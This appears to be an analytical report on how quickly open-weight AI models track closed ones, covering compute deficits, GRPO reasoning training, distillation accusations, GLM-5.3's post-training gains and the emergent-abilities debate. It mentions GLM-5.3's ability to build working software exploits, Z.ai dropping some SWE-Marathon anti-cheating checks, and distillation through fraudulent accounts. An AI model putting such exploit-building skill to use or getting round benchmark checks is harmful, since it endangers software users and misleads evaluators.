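The ECI offers a rough check on G. Closed models gain 14 points a year. At 2.7 points per doubling of effective compute, that requires 5.2 doublings a year, so G is about 36. This is close to the 40 that follows from Ho's best guess.

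With G at 40, a four-month lag matches a compute deficit of 3.4. The actual deficit is around 10, which leaves a factor of about three to explain. Much of that factor depends on how one measures the lag. Epoch AI's stricter rule gives a lag of six months, which matches a deficit of 6.3. The average score gap of 8 points matches a deficit of about eight, and the eight- to ten-month lag on private benchmarks is longer than a tenfold deficit would cause. So open-weight developers may have less of a hidden advantage than the four-month lag suggests.

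The formula also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both developers get the same methods at the same time, and that new methods don't help the larger budget more. It also assumes that the deficit stays constant. Training trends up to January 2025 imply that the deficit grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, a deficit of 10 would grow to 17 in a year, and the lag would rise from 7.5 to about 9 months. It is also unclear which deficit to use, because the ratio between two developers' total research budgets can differ from the ratio between their final training runs.

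### What fills the difference?

Epoch AI considered three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each shortens the lag only if it helps the smaller developer more than it helps the leaders. If both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Scarce compute can push developers toward efficient designs, and DeepSeek has invented several. But leading companies can test more ideas at large scale, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Transformers and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of compute. Open-weight developers therefore seem unlikely to be consistently better at finding new methods.

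Developers who copy a method don't have to discover what works. For example, a small academic team came fairly close to Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with about half the training compute and little public information. Copying still takes time. Even a company that understood a rival's method on release day might need three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving. Closed developers can also copy published open-weight methods, and the public weights make this easier.

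Training on a stronger model's outputs mostly helps the follower. Epoch AI guessed that it narrows the compute gap several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would cut an effective deficit of 10 to 3.3 and, with G at 40, shorten the lag from 7.5 months to just under four. That fits the measured average, but so would smaller savings combined with somewhat inflated benchmark scores.

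### Efficiency helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The access effect is that reaching a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, which also helps the leading developers.

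For example, suppose efficiency triples each year and a leader spends nine times as much as a follower. After two years, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's original one. By then the leader can also get nine times as much effective compute as before on the same budget, so the follower is still two years behind.

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to gain further from faster-growing budgets and private algorithms. But smaller developers catch up when useful performance has a ceiling. For example, once a classifier reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, extra compute can improve it only a little.

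Releasing weights bypasses the access effect, because users don't have to pay for training. Efficiency determines how many companies can produce a model with a given level of capability, but once one company releases its weights, that model is available to everyone with the hardware to run it.

### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually make models with small budgets nearly as good as the best. They call these "meek" models. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. They take the following relation between loss L and effective compute C:

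L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The small developer spends a constant $1,000 per training run, but its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year because hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with the same budget, these inputs give a loss gap that peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the leader has hundreds of thousands of times as much effective compute, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09 because no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7.

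Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models in a fixed price range were rapidly approaching the best models overall. But when they compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. The theory assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and the researchers were unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating people.

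*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the performance gap between two models closes depends on how performance is measured. If the score has an upper limit, such as 100%, the gap must eventually shrink to zero because both models approach the same limit. If the score has no limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow. If the score grows with the logarithm of compute, the gap keeps widening as long as the leader's compute grows faster.

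The same two models can illustrate both cases. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task with many steps. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the second model can finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

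The ECI has no maximum score, so the gap in ECI scores should not shrink if the compute deficit stays constant. The gap on individual benchmarks in the index will still shrink as both open-weight and closed models approach 100%. A closing gap on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are catching up overall.

Neither paper gives a useful forecast for the next year or two. Fogelson and colleagues stress that the gap on a bounded score can widen for a long time before it closes. The leading open-weight developers are also not "meek" in the papers' sense, because their budgets are growing.

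### Falling prices and consumer hardware

Most people use open-weight models without training any, so the price of running a model determines who can use a new capability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models offering the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the price for open-weight models fell about threefold a year. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition keeps their margins low and prices follow technical progress more closely.

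The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Meanwhile, running the newest top models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In November 2025, most of the best-value models on this test at low and medium prices were open-weight, while most of the highest-scoring models were closed.

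The compute needed to run AI models seems to have kept falling. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The capabilities of the best models also reach home computers fairly quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year. A model as large as Kimi K3 doesn't fit on such a card. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte card. When an open-weight model makes a large jump, companies that can rent a server can use it at once, while people who rely on their own computers have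 to wait for a smaller model to match it.

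## What could make open-weight progress jump or stall?

Training budgets and hardware change gradually, but a company can adopt a new training method within months and decide to publish a model within days. DeepSeek reproduced a method OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1, put the open-weight record about five months ahead of its trend. An even larger jump could follow if a leading closed developer published its best model. Stalls have been short so far because other companies took over whenever one stopped setting records.

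### More post-training on the same base model

A base model is the result of initial training on a large body of text. Making a new one is slow and expensive, but more post-training can sometimes improve an existing one a great deal in a couple of months. The best example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out 59 days earlier.

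The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, except for the Intelligence Index.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Long tasks at a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 | Z.ai |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming projects | 19.4 | 42.5 | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on real software flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 | Z.ai |
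| CyberGym | Finding and triggering known flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | Z.ai |
| Toolathlon Verified | Using many software tools | 59.9 | 73.0 | The benchmark's official service |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work (a rating) | 1508 | 1769 | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | Nine tests combined | 53 | 60 | Artificial Analysis |

The most dramatic figures come from Z.ai itself. On SWE-Marathon, it removed some of the benchmark's checks against cheating, because they could reject valid work, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead.

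The outside results also show a large improvement. GLM-5.3 leads GLM-5.2 by 261 points on GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings like those in chess. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer GLM-5.3's work about 82% of the time. The company Proximal tested GLM-5.3 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. The gains vary so much partly because GLM-5.2's scores left little room for improvement on CyberGym and a lot on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

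According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model using reinforcement learning in a large number of simulated workspaces, each with its own task. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was running slowly, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces by hand, so they had AI agents build them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

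Agents could speed up progress by writing training tasks. If developers no longer have to write these by hand, a company with spare chips can extend its post-training much faster than before.

#### How surprising were the cyber skills?

Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, so some improvement was unsurprising. But Z.ai had not intended such a large improvement at turning flaws into working attacks, according to DeepLearning.AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) confirmed this skill for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, finding that the model can build complete attacks on its own.

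Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and it has since published them. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. The delay was short, since open-weight models gain about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in two weeks at the long-run rate.

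#### Was it a discontinuity?

GLM-5.3 was a jump in particular skills, but not in the overall open-weight record. Its 60 points on the Intelligence Index only tied Kimi K3, which had come out a month earlier. (Artificial Analysis evidently rescaled the index afterwards, since the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October.)

Moonshot built K3 on a new and much larger base model, with 104 billion active parameters. GLM-5.3 reached the same index score with 40 billion. In this case, more post-training raised the score about as much as a bigger model did, although GLM-5.3 remained weak on tests of general knowledge.

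Post-training can also improve a model whose weights are already public. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence, so any company with enough chips and training tasks could have tried to make a similar improvement. A model's scores on release day are therefore a poor guide to the best performance people will eventually get from it.

### Copying a new method

With R1, an open-weight developer worked out a method that closed developers were already using. When OpenAI released its o1 models, it hid their full reasoning from users but disclosed that they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that more of this training improved results.

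DeepSeek already had most of what it needed to do the same. In February 2024 it had published a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and by December it had a strong new base model, V3. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a first version, R1-Zero, which learned as follows:

1. The base model received mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check.
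2. It wrote a group of different solutions to each problem.
3. A program rewarded correct answers and the proper format. It did not judge the reasoning.
4. Training made the better solutions in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The strength of each adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

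If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer a success is, the larger its advantage. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so GRPO needs a good base model that can solve hard problems at least occasionally. Older methods train a second model to predict how well each attempt should do. GRPO avoids training this second model by using the group average instead.

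R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The model's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training by teaching the base model with a few thousand readable examples.

Epoch AI compares this kind of copying to the four-minute mile, because once one company shows that something is possible, others are willing to put much more effort into it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1.

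R1 was the largest discontinuity in the ECI record. Together, V3 and R1 raised the open-weight frontier by 8.7 points in 39 days. This required an unusual combination of conditions: closed developers had just made a large advance, the method was fairly simple and cheap, and a suitable base model was ready. The next advance may be harder to copy if it depends on expensive training or if closed developers disclose less about it.

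Kimi K3 was the second-largest step, and it did not depend on a new method of this kind. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that R1 came from a company that switched to reasoning models very quickly, while K3 came from improving and scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training tasks. Open-weight developers can therefore also make a jump of several months without copying an advance.

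### Training on a stronger model's outputs

US officials and companies have repeatedly offered distillation as another explanation for Chinese progress. Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Closed developers don't usually reveal those probabilities in full, so outsiders use the text the teacher generates. They can train the student to imitate the teacher's answers, use the teacher to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, or have the teacher create new training tasks. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors use their models this way without permission.

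#### How much does it help?

Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves compute several-fold rests on patchy evidence. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models, the resulting models scored as well on GPQA Diamond, the science test, as models trained with several times more compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was more than a hundredfold. The large difference suggests that results on one or two benchmarks exaggerate the general benefit. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation saved in that case.

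At the rough rate of 2.7 ECI points per doubling of compute, a threefold saving in compute would add about 4 points and a sixfold saving about 7. A developer would get this gain once, when it started to distill. If it already distills from the best closed models, distilling from their successors helps it keep up but gives no new advantage.

The student model's size also limits how much distillation can achieve. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while its students scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Distillation can't entirely replace reinforcement learning either, because a model that must act in many different environments needs to learn from its own mistakes.

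#### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic also reported that it traced some of the traffic to particular employees, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

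More accusations followed:

- OpenAI told members of a House committee in February that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distill American models, as Defense One (2026) reported.
- In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).
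- Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the largest distillation campaign known so far, as described by Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.
- Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported.
- OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

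Anthropic's numbers give a rough idea of how much the distillation could have mattered. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, Moonshot collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion. Distilling R1 into a smaller model takes around 4 billion tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax therefore had enough to improve their post-training substantially, while DeepSeek's total looks too small to do the same unless it also used other sources or chose its questions very well.

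The companies with the most alleged distillation have not set the most records. On Anthropic's February list of alleged distillation, MiniMax had by far the most exchanges with Claude, but it has never held the ECI open-weight record. Alibaba last set a record in July 2025. Z.ai was not on the February list and set two records in 2026. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have missed some campaigns and the companies differ in many other ways, but it suggests that access to Claude's outputs is not enough to lead the field.

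#### Do copied models fall short outside benchmarks?

According to Defense One, Kratsios also argued in his April memo that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals but can look comparable on selected benchmarks.

This is plausible. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled, often do worse than the full-size ones on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Open-weight models also lag longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which fits the claim, but tuning to public tests could also explain that without any distillation. Kimi K3 did fall short of Fable 5 on professional work, but not by much. Mozilla reported a 92-point lead for Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time.

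#### Did distillation produce Kimi K3?

Lambert concluded from K3's quality that distillation explained at most a relatively small part of it. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quoted a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen also reported that several AI experts criticized the lack of evidence for the US accusation of IP theft.

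Xian's timing argument counts against the idea that K3's initial training relied on Fable 5's outputs. Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, which allows a little more time, but a base model of K3's size must have been far along by then. The argument is weaker for post-training, the last stage, where a few billion tokens can make a difference. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, for which Anthropic had already reported millions of exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case the company had disrupted by August involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

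Lambert is probably right about K3's jump. Moonshot had allegedly been distilling Claude since before February, so K2.6, released in April, could have benefited too, but K3 gained more than twice as many points over K2.6 as K2.6 had over K2.5. K3 had a larger base model and a more efficient design than K2.6, and these changes explain its larger gain better than distillation does. Distillation may have improved both models.

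### A leading developer publishing its best model

A company with a better closed model could raise the open-weight record overnight by publishing its weights. This would require no new research or training run, and the record would rise by the gap between that model's score and the best open-weight score on that day.

Llama 3.1-405B came closest to this in July 2024, when it matched the best public closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step was small because Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B had already reached 125.3, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.

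OpenAI and Amazon could also have paid for a bigger jump, but neither gpt-oss-120b nor Ergo set an overall record. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights in August 2025, the record would have risen by four or five points, about as much as K3 raised it.

Releasing the weights of the best closed model would usually have a larger effect. In early 2026, the best closed model was on average seven months of progress ahead of the best open-weight model. If its weights were released one month after the previous open-weight record, it would be about six months ahead of the trend, slightly more than R1 was. Releasing a model that its developer had kept from the general public could have an even larger effect. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model would have raised the open-weight record by about 10 points, based on scaling01's estimate of its score. That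 would have put the open-weight frontier nearly nine months ahead of the trend.

At the long-run rate, other open-weight developers would then take about seven months to close an average gap, so the jump would probably lead to a plateau longer than any in the ECI record. They might catch up sooner, because full access to the weights would let them distill the model properly and study how it works. A single release would therefore bring progress forward without necessarily making it faster afterwards. If a leading closed developer published every new model, the lag would disappear, but the open-weight frontier would then rise only as fast as the closed one.

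Commercial incentives are the main reason to doubt that this will happen. Lambert argues that Chinese companies first published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. A leading company already has customers it can charge. Companies therefore have the strongest reasons to publish when their models are behind, and publishing those models does little to advance the frontier.

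Companies just behind the leaders are more likely to produce a jump. Alibaba used to keep its largest models closed, but days after K3's launch it said it would publish Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Mozilla wrote in September that a major American developer had also returned to open weights. R1 had a similar effect on Baidu, which gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

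### What could stop releases?

A stall would be an unusually long wait for the next open-weight record. The longest so far in the ECI data was 144 days.

#### Companies that close their models

A company can quickly change its policy on releasing open models, as Meta did. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favor of open models when Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, but Meta has since offered its Muse Spark models only through its own services. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Meta apparently planned to release open versions of its new generation "eventually".

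Meta's change did not stop open-weight progress. Meta had set four of the first ten records in the ECI table, but other developers beat its last one within weeks. Muse Spark might not have set a record even if Meta had released its weights. In July 2026, Lambert roughly ranked AI companies by their best models and put Meta sixth, behind both Moonshot and Z.ai.

A decision by Moonshot or Z.ai to stop publishing weights would matter more now, and both have a reason to consider it because they lose revenue to other companies that host their published models. So far they have only delayed releases briefly, as Moonshot did for 11 days with K3.

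#### Chinese export rules

Because Chinese companies now release the most capable open-weight models, Beijing's policy is the most important factor in whether releases continue. In a speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI. Lambert took this as a sign that the government did not consider current models too dangerous to publish.

In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The exemption protects existing public models, but a developer might need a licence before releasing a new one, and the government could delay or refuse that licence. *MOFCOM's New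 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The proposal has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft came out. A final version's effect would depend on how officials use the licensing process, and quick, routine approval would hardly show up in the data.

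#### American restrictions

The US government has considered several limits on Chinese open-weight models. Lambert quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department discussed adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Mozilla wrote that by September 2026 Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

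Even a ban would mostly change who in the United States could legally use the models. Moonshot could still publish weights in China, and people elsewhere could still download them. A ban would slow the open-weight frontier only indirectly, for example if Chinese developers lost so many users that publishing was no longer worthwhile. A rule against publishing American weights would stop companies such as Amazon, but those companies have not been setting records.

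Measures against distillation could have a more direct effect. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation and authorize sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains. Closed developers can also block suspicious accounts or keep their best models to themselves. If distillation saves an open-weight developer two-thirds of its compute, losing it completely would set the developer back about 4 ECI points, or a little under four months of progress. These measures are unlikely to stop distillation completely, because resellers can open new accounts when old ones are blocked.

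Competition from open-weight models could eventually slow closed developers too, which would leave fewer advances for the open-weight developers who rely on copying them. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has argued that cheap open-weight models cut closed developers' profits and make it harder for them to raise money for future models. Lambert agrees about the direction of this effect.

#### How long might a stall last?

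If all Chinese developers stopped publishing weights after Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next open-weight record would most likely come from the United States. By Raschka's measurements, the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about 12 weeks of closed progress behind K3.1 Pro. If American companies kept up that pace, one of them could set a new record within three or four months of Ergo's release, and the wait between records would be close to the longest so far. The stall would be much longer if American companies also stopped publishing weights, or if they depended heavily on methods that Chinese developers no longer shared.

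## Why can a skill appear suddenly while average scores rise smoothly?

Many useful tasks require every step in a long series to go right, so a small improvement in each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. An average over many benchmarks changes little when this happens on one of them. If a model's score on one of 41 equally weighted benchmarks rose from 0% to 80%, the average would rise by only about two percentage points. GLM-5.3 scored six times as high as its predecessor on one test of command-line work but gained only seven points on the Intelligence Index.

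### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, then:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

The table shows what this means for a task with 32 steps.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before the first mistake | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
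| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the model's success rate per step from 90% to 97% makes it 11 times as likely to finish the task, but only slightly more than doubles the average number of steps it completes. An evaluator who counts completed tasks would therefore see a new skill, even though counting completed steps would show steady improvement.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task a model can finish with a chosen probability s:

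length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At even odds, the same improvement from 90% to 97% lengthens that task from between six and seven steps to nearly 23.

Both formulas assume that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that one mistake ruins the task. But models can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10% of steps wrong but learns to repair 70% of its mistakes. Only 3% of steps are then left with an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of finishing a 32-step task rises from 3% to 38%. Better recovery alone can therefore produce a jump. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR compared failed attempts by GPT-4 and a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

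Making one mistake can also make a model more likely to make others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best open-weight model tested, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more errors later. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning models.

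DeepSeek's R1 could complete more than 100 steps in a single turn, while its V3 model, answering without writing out its reasoning, could not complete four. But R1 scored only 6.6 points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference in step counts exaggerates the effect of the training, because V3 might also have done better if it had been allowed to write out its reasoning.

#### Do real tasks follow the formula?

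In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's software tasks. If a model has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. The tasks it can finish 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it can finish half the time. METR found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so the simplest version of the formula does not fit well.

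Ord later concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, suppose a model attempts 32-step tasks and gets 99% of steps right on half of them and 80% on the other half. It gets through the first ten steps on 51% of tasks and through all 32 on 36%. Averaged over all tasks, it seems to get 93% of the first ten steps right and 98.5% of the rest. No task became easier along the way, but the model failed most of the hard tasks early, so the later steps come mostly from easy ones.

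Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, in which a short task and a task twice as long began with the same steps. In all four, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. Predictions of success on long tasks will therefore tend to be too high if they are based on success rates from short ones.

### The debate over emergent abilities

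Researchers argued about sudden skills well before AI agents could do long tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then did much better. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

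People can misjudge why a model fails at a task. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later managed the task with the same basic design and more training compute.

Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring could be part of the explanation. A test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer hides partial progress. On six of their tasks, the models' predictions of the right answer improved while their scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick a category.

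Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method explained most of these sudden jumps. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has five digits. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, because all five digits must be right, just as every step of a long task must be.

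"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether strict scoring rules make gradual gains look sudden. Giving GPT-3 models partial credit for addition and multiplication turned the jumps into smooth curves. With many more test questions, even the small models had low but real success rates under the strict scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also created artificial "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough rule.

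#### The replies

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. The researchers, some of whom worked at Zhipu (now Z.ai), trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the two multiple-choice tests they checked, the researchers found the same threshold in the probability that models gave to the correct answer, even though that probability can change gradually.

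Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make some jumps disappear, but it can improve when a model becomes less confident without getting any better at picking the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

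Partial credit can be similarly misleading. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task. Counting the wrong pieces of each answer gave a smoother curve, but that count correlated poorly with how often the model found the word. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, adds that part of the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues used a very demanding definition of a jump. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on their scale, far below the cutoff of 100.

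Chance in training can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into two clusters, one that learned the skill and one that failed, even when scored on a continuous scale. Making the model larger can gradually raise the odds that a run learns the skill, but someone who trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

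Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the early examples, especially in arithmetic, but their argument does not show that every jump comes from scoring. The practical problem of predicting when a skill will appear also remains largely unsolved, because researchers may identify the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, as Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

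### Can smoother measures predict a jump?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The rest included tasks where scores jumped, fluctuated or got worse as models improved. Realistic changes in the data or the experimental setup could also change a task's pattern. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures reduce this irregularity but do not eliminate it.

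Training loss often predicts a model's skills better than compute does, since models with the same loss tend to have the same skills. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Instead of loss, the 2026 paper measures how well a model predicts the steps in experts' solutions. This measure can rank models on hard tasks that the researchers held back, but the ranking doesn't show when any of the models will begin to succeed.

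More basically, loss in initial training doesn't measure skills that open-weight models gain later. R1 and GLM-5.3 gained their new skills through post-training on an existing base model, so the base model's loss would have been little help in predicting them.

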